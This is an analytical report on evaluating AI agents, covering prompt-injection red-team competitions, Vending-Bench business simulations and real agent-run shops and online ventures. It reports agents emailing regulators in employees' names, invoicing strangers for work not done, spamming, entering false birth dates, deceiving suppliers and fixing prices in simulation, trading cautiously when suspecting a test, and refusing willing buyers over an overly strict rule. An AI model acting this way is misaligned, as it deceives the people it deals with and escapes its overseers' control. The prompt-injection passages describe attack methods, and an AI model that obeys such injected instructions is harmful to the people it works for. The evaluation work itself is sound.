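Red teams find failures that ordinary customers do not partly because attackers learn with practice. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long public competition, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) calls the largest of its kind up to then. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get agents to break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts across 22 models and 44 simulated workplace scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. OpenAI's o3 model joined late, after its attackers had practised on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate against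 it. The reporters who met the second version of Claudius had a similar advantage.

Attackers' learning doesn't always show up in their total number of successes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition, held in late 2025, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers as a group didn't become steadily more effective. But for several models, attempts began to succeed more often partway through, perhaps because someone had found an approach that worked widely and others had reused it.

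Attackers' effort also varies. Participants in the late-2025 competition chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. If the two best attackers missed a round, that round's models would look safer than they were. In an office trial with no prize, effort also depends on whether employees still find it fun to trick the agent.

The tests also change. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round to keep the test current. This helps developers find new weaknesses, but a lower attack success rate in August than in April could mean either safer models or harder scenarios.

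Success rates can also be defined differently. The spring 2025 competition had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The organisers' overall figure, which uses user sessions as the unit, is 12.7%. Comparing a per-attempt rate from one competition with a per-session rate from another could suggest a large trend that doesn't exist.

### How to make the results comparable

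The simplest remedy is to replay the same attacks against each new model. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 attacks that had worked in the competition and ran them against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Because the attacks were the same, this comparison is much better evidence of progress than two separate competitions would be.

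A fixed set of attacks has its own bias, though. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest. The few that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A set made up mostly of attacks on weak models will make a strong model look nearly immune. The method also changed which model came last. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable in the live competition, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse in the replay. The organisers also gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and training against those may not make the developer's next model safer from new attacks.

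So each round also needs fresh attacks, and the old model should be tested again alongside the new one. The same people should attack both models during the same weeks, without knowing which is which. The late-2025 competition hid the models' names from its participants. The newsroom could have done something similar by running the two versions of Claudius on separate machines and assigning reporters to them at random.

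Attackers also need a fixed budget of attempts or hours. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one attack method succeeded 89% of the time with 392 tries at each goal, and another succeeded 31% of the time with one try. An attack that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the study couldn't show which method was better.

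This formula can't safely convert results from one attempt budget to another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figures for ten and 100 attempts would be about 38% and over 99%. Some targets are probably much harder than others, so extra attempts at those achieve little. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate for a single attempt and for several larger budgets.

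They also need to hold the agent's surroundings constant, because a success rate from one environment would be misleading as a general statement about the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

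The person or program that judges whether attacks succeeded can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems. An automated judge is 80% accurate for both systems but makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A business trial can avoid much of this problem by counting events that appear in the accounts, such as a sale below cost or goods sent out without payment.

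A trial should score friendly and hostile conditions separately, because a single profit figure for both isn't enough to predict how a shop would do with a different mix of customers. Suppose a shop earns $200 a week from ordinary customers and loses $100 for every hour that someone spends manipulating it. It breaks even at two hours of manipulation a week, so it could be viable in a dentist's waiting room but lose money in a newsroom, where more people might try to manipulate it.

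Some published results come close to this standard. The Decoder reports that on a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts allowed, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest gains in agent safety. These results are good evidence that robustness can improve from one model to the next, but they don't show how Opus 5 would respond to a forged board decision after two weeks of arguing with reporters.

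### Does robustness decide which jobs agents can hold?

The newsroom trial suggests that robustness will determine when agents can hold positions in an organisation, and that forecasts based on capability will give dates that are too early. An agent that buys, sells or manages will meet people who gain from misleading it. They look for its weakest point, so good average performance is little protection.

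The argument depends on robustness lagging behind capability, and the evidence for that is mixed. Across the 13 models in the late-2025 prompt-injection competition, those that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation between score and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, however, the more capable ones were also harder to attack, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than raw capability. Robustness may well lag behind capability, but forecasters have no reason to assume that it doesn't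 improve.

A stronger objection is that firms already employ people who can be deceived, and they manage the risk by setting spending limits, requiring a second signature, separating the person who orders from the person who pays, and auditing the books. If the same controls work for agents, a firm can use an agent that is easy to fool, as long as fooling it does little harm. Neither of the red-team studies with the most alarming stories is good evidence against this, because Shapira and colleagues deliberately placed no restrictions on the tools their agents could use, and the newsroom's controls had obvious gaps.

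The $80 limit on orders, for example, capped each purchase but apparently not the total, so the agent could have placed twelve $80 orders and spent $960 of its $1,000. It also did not restrict prices, which is where the reporters succeeded the second time. A checkout program that rejected any price below cost would have protected the shop whatever the agents concluded about the board. Cash was supposed to guard the prices, but it was also a language model, and the reporters' documents fooled it too.

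The second-signature rule also depends on the signatories making different mistakes. If a forgery fools each of two people 10% of the time, independently, it fools both only 1% of the time. If the two signatories are copies of one model that fall for the same forgeries, the figure stays near 10%. Using two different models may help less than a firm would hope. In the late-2025 competition, one group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If a firm has agents in 50 branches, a trick discovered in one could work in all of them the same afternoon, which rarely happens with 50 human managers.

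Controls also cost money. Spending three minutes checking each of an agent's 50 weekly orders takes a person two and a half hours a week, which is a small expense if the agent replaces a full-time buyer. Reordering known products from approved suppliers is easy to control this way because software can enforce the supplier list, the budget and the price range. For jobs like that, capability probably matters more than robustness. Hiring, negotiating and managing people are harder to control, because much of the work is deciding whom to believe and when to make an exception, and a person who had to approve every exception would still be doing most of the job.

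## Do models improve steadily at running simulated businesses?

Too much changed between versions for the office shop or the newsroom to show whether each new model runs a business better than the last. In a simulation, evaluators can put dozens of models through the same months of trading. The longest published record of such tests comes from Andon Labs' Vending-Bench and its successor, Vending-Bench 2.

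### A day in the simulation

In the first version, from February 2025, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. It pays $2 a day to run the machine and goes bankrupt if it can't pay for ten days in a row.

Each morning the agent learns what sold the day before and whether it has new email. It then acts by calling tools. Each call moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, depending on the tool, and one tool skips to the next morning. The agent can search the web, write emails, and check its balance and storeroom stock. It has to instruct a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to do physical work such as filling the machine, changing prices or collecting the cash.

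To buy stock, the agent searches for wholesalers near its address and emails them. If the email address belongs to a real company, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a reply overnight, using facts about that company from the web. An order must state the products, the quantities, the delivery address and the account to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are in the storeroom.

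The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o makes up a normal price, a normal number of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words. In its simplest form it would be

sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − normal price) / normal price) × day × month × weather × variety + noise

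Suppose a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price to $2.50, a 25% increase, would cut sales by 37.5%, to about six cans. The day, month and weather terms make sales higher on a sunny weekend in June than on a wet Monday in February. The variety term raises sales when the machine offers a good range of products and cuts them by up to half when the range is excessive.

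Besides its scratchpad, the agent has one database for labelled facts, such as a supplier's account number, and another for passages that it can search by meaning. A run ends after 2,000 messages. The score is the agent's net worth, including its unsold stock and any money still in the machine.

### What happened in February 2025

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, and two of them had a higher average than the one person who played. The results for five models and the person were:

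| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three good runs averaged almost $3,400. The second-placed model, o3-mini, made money in four of its five runs, but much less.

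The comparison with the person also depends on how long each run lasted. Runs were limited by number of messages, so agents that did more each day got through fewer days. The person reached day 67 and gained $344, or about $5 a day. The model o3-mini gained $407, but its runs lasted roughly 107 days on average, judging by the day its sales stopped and how far through the run that was. Its gain was therefore a little under $4 a day, so it beat the person on net worth but probably not on daily profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well ahead on both measures, at about $14 a day.

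Most of the failures began when an agent told its helper to fill the machine before the goods had arrived. A supplier's email had given a delivery date, and the agent sent the instruction on the morning of that date. The goods were not due until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents often concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

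In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", then refused to continue because the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after hundreds of despairing messages, when the agent worked out from the date on an old email that its goods had been delivered and started selling again.

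The evidence suggests that the agents didn't stop selling because they ran out of memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped 51 days, on average, after its context window filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across the models, the correlation between the date the context window filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, a longer context window made results worse. Taking notes didn't guarantee that an agent would use them, as Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never read one back.

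Because one quirk of the delivery schedule set off so many collapses, the scores partly measure how well a model handles that quirk. A model trained to recheck a delivery before reacting might have scored much higher without being any better at business. But real deliveries are often late, and an agent that can't handle one arriving a few hours late isn't ready to run a shop.

### Vending-Bench 2

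Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, based on problems with its real vending machines. The agent again starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but the run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they promised, and even honest suppliers expect the agent to haggle. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

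The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock no longer counts, so scores from this version can't be joined into one series with scores from the first. In the first version, only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini finished with more than the original $500 in cash. The rest of their wealth was in goods, and the best Sonnet run kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storeroom. Under the new rule, the other nine runs would have counted as losses, though the agents might have behaved differently if they had known that only cash mattered.

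The best scores on Vending-Bench 2, by the date of each model's release, are:

| Release | Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

GPT-6 Astra's release began on 3 September (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October. It opened the model to the public on 10 November, according to Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026). A mid-November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), gives Gemini 4 Carbon's score.

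The best score tripled in a year. By late September, Andon Labs had fitted a straight line to the scores of the record-setting models. The line rises by $822 a month and accounts for 95% of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.95). Progress doesn't depend on one company, since the best Chinese models had improved faster, by $1,047 a month, though they were about 111 days behind.

But a series of records can only go up, so it will look fairly steady even if most new models are disappointing. Andon Labs had 63 models on its leaderboard in September, and only a handful of them ever held the record. Testing more models also gives luck more chances to produce a high score. Successive models from the same developer give a better idea of what to expect from the next release:

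| Family | Scores, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: $5,422; 5.2: $9,628 |
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Astra: $15,515; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| GLM | 5.2: $8,314; 5.3: $8,164 |

xAI's Grok models have improved fairly steadily, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the gain at about $930 a month. Anthropic's Claude Opus models have not improved steadily. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5 then beat Opus 4.7's score by only about 2%, and Opus 5.5 did worse than both. Anyone who had followed only Anthropic's models since April would have concluded that progress had stopped, but OpenAI's scores roughly doubled from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

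Some of these differences are too small to take seriously. Andon Labs gives Opus 5 a margin of about $2,100 either way, which is several times its lead over Opus 4.7 and also larger than the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The number of runs in each average is also unclear, since the leaderboard lists five and the September post gives six, with the same scores for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.

Other setbacks have less to do with ability. Opus 4.8 was also less inclined to deceive suppliers or fix prices with competitors, both of which are profitable in this simulation. Fable 5.2 came 12th, partly because it suspected it was being tested and traded cautiously. 新智元 reports that it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly, and paid 40% more than others for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the result, because the model also had trouble keeping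 track of things. A final balance therefore reflects both a model's ability and what it is willing to do, and a developer can change that willingness without changing the model's ability.

### From staying coherent to buying cheaply

Consistency has improved at least as much as the averages. In the first version of Vending-Bench, the standard deviation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five results (the typical distance of a run from the average) was at least 70% of its average. GPT-6 Astra's margin of error on Vending-Bench 2 is $1,074, or 7% of its average. If that margin is a standard error and not a standard deviation, individual runs would vary by about 15%. Either spread is too small for the average to include two runs in which the agent gave up in the first month.

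In early 2025, nearly every model used its tools less as the simulated months passed, and a high score on the benchmark mostly meant that the agent had kept working. The best models on Vending-Bench 2 now keep up the same pace for the whole simulated year. Andon Labs says they also find good prices by haggling persistently or looking for better suppliers. Among models that no longer break down, the ranking probably depends more on purchasing than on long-term coherence.

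The breakdowns that made early agents useless for unsupervised work have become much rarer, at least in a setting like this one. But further gains in the score may be weak evidence that an agent could keep a larger and messier organisation running, since those gains might come almost entirely from buying soda at a lower price.

The cost of running the agent also affects how large the recent gains look. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380. An owner might reasonably prefer Sol, even though it never held the record.

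### Better than a person, or a quarter as good?

The first Vending-Bench compared models with a person who had never seen the task. The second compares them with what Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could make in a year, about $63,000. Sherwood News' *gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at launch, fell far short of this. Its $5,478 was about 9% of the estimate, and Gemini 4 Carbon's $16,484 is about 26%.

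If the person from the first version had kept making $5 a day for a year, they would have finished with about $2,400. The two versions differ too much for this to be a serious estimate, but it shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Gemini 3 Pro would have made more than twice as much as the person but less than a tenth of what was possible. The first comparison suggests that AI overtook human shopkeepers some time ago, and the second that it has a long way to go.

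Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes the second view. It describes the $63,000 as a strong human strategy and concludes that even the top models "capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". This overstates the evidence, because the figure is an estimate of what is achievable, not a skilled person's actual result. Real experts also overpay suppliers, misjudge demand and forget to reorder. The best human vending operators might make $50,000 in this simulation, or they might make $15,000, a level GPT-6 Astra has already reached.

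The original baseline is weak in a different way, because it records only a beginner's first five hours. The person learned that haggling helped and that offering a wide range of products helped show what sold, but missed the weekend rise in sales that Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed. A second attempt would probably have gone better. The person also thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, which is plausible but untested.

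A better human baseline wouldn't be very expensive. At the pace of the first human run, a simulated year would take about 27 hours. At $30 an hour, that comes to roughly $820, about the same as one run of GPT-6 Astra. The baseline could use ten people with experience of buying for shops. Each would play twice, so that the second attempt measured skill rather than familiarity with the rules. The results would show whether the best agents are ahead of a typical professional and how much professionals differ from one another.

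### Do other simulations show the same thing?

CEO-Bench, the 500-day startup simulation, uses a third kind of baseline, a program that follows fixed rules. The program did better than every model Chen and colleagues tested, and few of those models finished with more than the $1 million they started with.

A rule-based baseline is useful because fixed rules are a low bar for running a business. If the rules outperform the agent, the agent's extra flexibility has done more harm than good. A vending simulation could use a similar baseline, such as a program that always restocks the same ten drinks from the first honest supplier at a fixed markup. An agent that made $10,000 would look much less impressive if the program made $9,000.

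A study in the journal *Strategy Science* tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise in which the player runs a battery company and divides research money between the existing product and a new technology that may replace it. Scores rose from older models to newer ones and passed the average for MBA students. The study qualifies this finding for models from mid-to-late 2025, so it is good evidence of progress up to about that point but not since. The exercise also differs from the vending machine simulation in that the player makes a few large investment decisions rather than thousands of small ones about stock.

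Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from their different baselines. Models have done better than one beginner at running a vending machine and the average MBA student at a strategy exercise. They have done worse than a calculated strategy for the vending machine and a set of rules designed for a simulated startup. We would expect this if current agents are better than ordinary players but worse than someone who already knows how the game works. Neither pair of results is enough on its own to show whether AI can manage a business.

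The other simulations are harder to use as evidence of a trend. YC-Bench ran each model with three random seeds. A seed fixes the chance events in a run, so every model can face the same ones. This design is good for comparing models, but it can't show much about how fast they are improving unless they come from several generations.

In CoffeeBench, a model's income also depends on how well the other five firms trade. If all six firms switched to a better model, each might earn no more than before, because the firms it buys from and sells to would also trade better. The scores would then not show the improvement. To measure it, evaluators would have to keep the same five opponents for years and change only the model running the sixth firm.

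The team that built E-Commerce Bench also makes the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that does best on it. The result may still be right, but people who build a test know what it rewards, and that knowledge can influence how they train a model even if they don't intend to cheat. A win on somebody else's simulation would be more convincing.

### Do the same models come out on top?

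Profits from a vending machine, a startup and a coffee roaster aren't on a common scale, so the best way to compare simulations is by the order in which they rank the same models. One small comparison is possible within Andon Labs' own work. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. In September 2026, three new models played both the ordinary version and four games in the Arena:

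| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol was well ahead in both sets of results, which Andon Labs describes as matching. But the other two models changed places. Grok was $1,302 ahead of Opus when each played alone and $164 behind when they competed.

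Kendall's tau is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that the two tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here two of the three pairs agree and one doesn't, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 exactly reversed ones. With only three models, two unrelated tests would produce identical rankings one time in six, so even a tau of 1 would have been weak evidence. The $164 gap is also small enough that a fifth game could have reversed it.

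The two versions also share most of their rules, and the same company wrote both. If adding competition alone can reverse the order of two models, running a startup with staff and bad-faith clients could change the rankings more. GPT-6 Sol's large lead would probably hold in a modestly different setting, but smaller leads might not, so they are a poor guide for a firm choosing an agent to manage contracts.

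## How do agents fare with real customers and real money?

A vending simulation sends customers to the machine every day. During 2026, agents also ran businesses that had to find their own customers, including a café in Stockholm, a shop in San Francisco and more than 20 small online ventures. None of these businesses made a profit, but the agents did some parts of the work much better than others.

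Andon Labs organised most of these trials. Its *Safety Report* (2025) explains that the company thinks building safe AI requires real-world data and wants to expose problems before they can do widespread harm. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. People in these offices usually tried to trick the agents several times a day, whereas the businesses of 2026 were open to the public, most of whom did not try this.

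### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs signed a lease in Stockholm and handed it to Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona had a $21,000 budget and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. The café opened on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026).

Mona handled the setup well. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also advertised for baristas, interviewed candidates by voice call and hired two. About 30 people, some with doctorates, applied for the job that went to Kajetan Grzelczak. Mona chose him for his four years of experience making coffee. The baristas prepare and serve everything. An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical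 side, though she rarely visits.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports revenue of 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in the first two weeks. One customer paid Mona $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments fell within those two weeks, they made up more than a quarter of the revenue, and a café can't count on such sales every month.

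By May, sales had reached $5,700, but Mona had spent more than $16,000. Andon Labs hoped the spending was mostly setup costs, but some of it was clearly waste. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and paid for expensive emergency deliveries instead.

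Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suspects that Mona loses the record of an old order once it drops out of the context window. This could explain why Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery. It explains less well why Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona then suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. A reliable list of past orders would prevent duplicates, but the agent would still need information about what the kitchen can cook.

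Mona also sent emails to city regulators in the names of two employees. An evaluator who checked only whether the paperwork got done would have missed this.

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Gemini had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and brought in about $9,000, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. Lukas Petersson showed a chart of the café's profit at a conference that summer, and AI Engineer (2026) describes the profit as improving modestly after the change. However, only Gemini's time running the café included the burst of press attention at the opening.

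Another reason for caution is that an agent can improve its profit for a few weeks simply by not restocking, so the recovery may not mean that GPT-5.5 was the better manager. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that during a visit in June, most of the menu was unavailable and Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns. Grzelczak did find the new Mona more demanding. It checked the stock down to the last box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns.

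The screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting 300,000, a loss of about $26,000. The starting sum is higher than the $21,000 reported in May, perhaps because Andon Labs had added money. The chart that leaves out fixed costs shows only about $6,000 of the loss. That $6,000 better measures how well the agent trades, but the full $26,000 is closer to what an owner would care about.

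### A shop with a three-year lease

Andon Market opened in San Francisco the same month. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and deals with people by phone and email.

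People took part in the shop's first dismissal, although Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that such businesses have zero human "decision-makers". *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but the lateness continued. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

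Luna's judgement was reasonable once Andon Labs asked for it. But people did the hard part of the task, which was noticing that the warnings weren't working and that it was time to do something else. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. Luna would have passed a test that began with Andon Labs' question.

Luna was then too quick to fill the vacancy. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs everyone who works at the shop and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by the agent can't by itself take away anyone's livelihood.

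Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes two journalists' accounts from September. A reporter from SFGate, a local news site, visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The stock was a mix of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. To buy a can of Olipop, a soda, the reporter had to order it by telephone from Luna, the store's AI, while a clerk stood at the counter. Luna apparently misheard the name and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

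In the other account, from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the clerk, Felix, says it felt "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers. It also kept asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster, and he sometimes ignored its requests so that he could stay on the shop floor. He still considered it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

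By then the shop had $60,000 left. It had been losing about $8,000 a month, and at that rate the money would run out in seven or eight months. The lease had more than two years left.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of radio stations. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents in Andon Labs' live trials planned poorly over the long term and were susceptible to manipulation, but it doesn't give separate results for the stations and the shops.

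### Online businesses with no premises

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, has twice had an agent run an online business, which ought to suit agents better because there is no kitchen equipment to overlook. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow a working iPhone app. The app gained five users and no revenue, and the agent's cash fell from $350 to $250.50.

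Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses*, published in September 2026, describes a larger trial. Seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it started sending strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, which came to $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of the trial, in one case for more than 40 hours in a row.

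Andon Labs prohibited unsolicited messages in its own online trial, Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench). The businesses opened on 30 November 2026, and the company published the results on 5 December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. The agents had to come up with the ideas themselves.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could create other agents to help. Each business had to make refunds easy, deliver every order within 24 hours, and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

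Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the result for each business:

| Model | Business | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 |
| | Shack Atlas | 0 | −$30 |
| | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | −$64 |
| | Jolly Take | 0 | −$81 |
| | Gathered Portrait | 0 | −$254 |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 |
| | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 |
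| | Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
| | Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
| | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Pine & Crew | 0 | −$130 |
| | ClearLoad | 1 | −$265 |
| | Hearthwish | 0 | −$273 |
| | Giltpost | 0 | −$303 |
| | DayRun Print | 0 | −$311 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **−$2,742** |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first despite making no sales, with an average loss of $89 per business. Fable lost an average of $203 and Neon $256. Five businesses per model is a small sample, and Fable's average depends heavily on its funeral programmes business. Without it, Fable would have lost about $128 per business.

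The losses exclude the cost of running the models, which could be much larger. In Bottleneck Labs' September trial, model fees were about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on everything else.

Astra won because it did so little. Its advertising came to only $65 for each business. It wouldn't agree to websites' terms for its businesses, and it turned away people who were ready to pay because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly. All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that spent nothing would have beaten them all.

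An owner whose agent can't find a profitable product would rather lose $89 than $256, so caution can be good management. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra's case for doing nothing was based more on pessimism than on data. Fable's results support this view. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its adverts into purchases, so its 11 sales took about 650 clicks. Its businesses spent roughly $1,710 in total, and if nearly all of that went on advertising, a click cost about $2.60. At that price, $65 buys 25 clicks. A business with Fable's conversion rate would make no sales from 25 clicks about two times in three (0.983²⁵ ≈ 0.65), so Astra couldn't have learned much about demand from any one of its businesses.

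Fable took in $698, including $316 from four energy-code reports for builders and $338 from two orders for funeral programmes. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses but also the biggest loss, so it must have spent about $840 to get those two orders.

Neon was the most independent of the three and did tasks itself that the other agents passed to a person. It also entered made-up birth dates on two sign-up forms, while Fable refused to enter a false one. Neon may therefore have been more independent partly because it was willing to do things it shouldn't. The trial was supposed to involve no human help, but one agent, Astra, asked for it 21 times. A profit from any of these businesses would have been hard to interpret without a record of which requests people granted.

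### Opening a business and keeping it going

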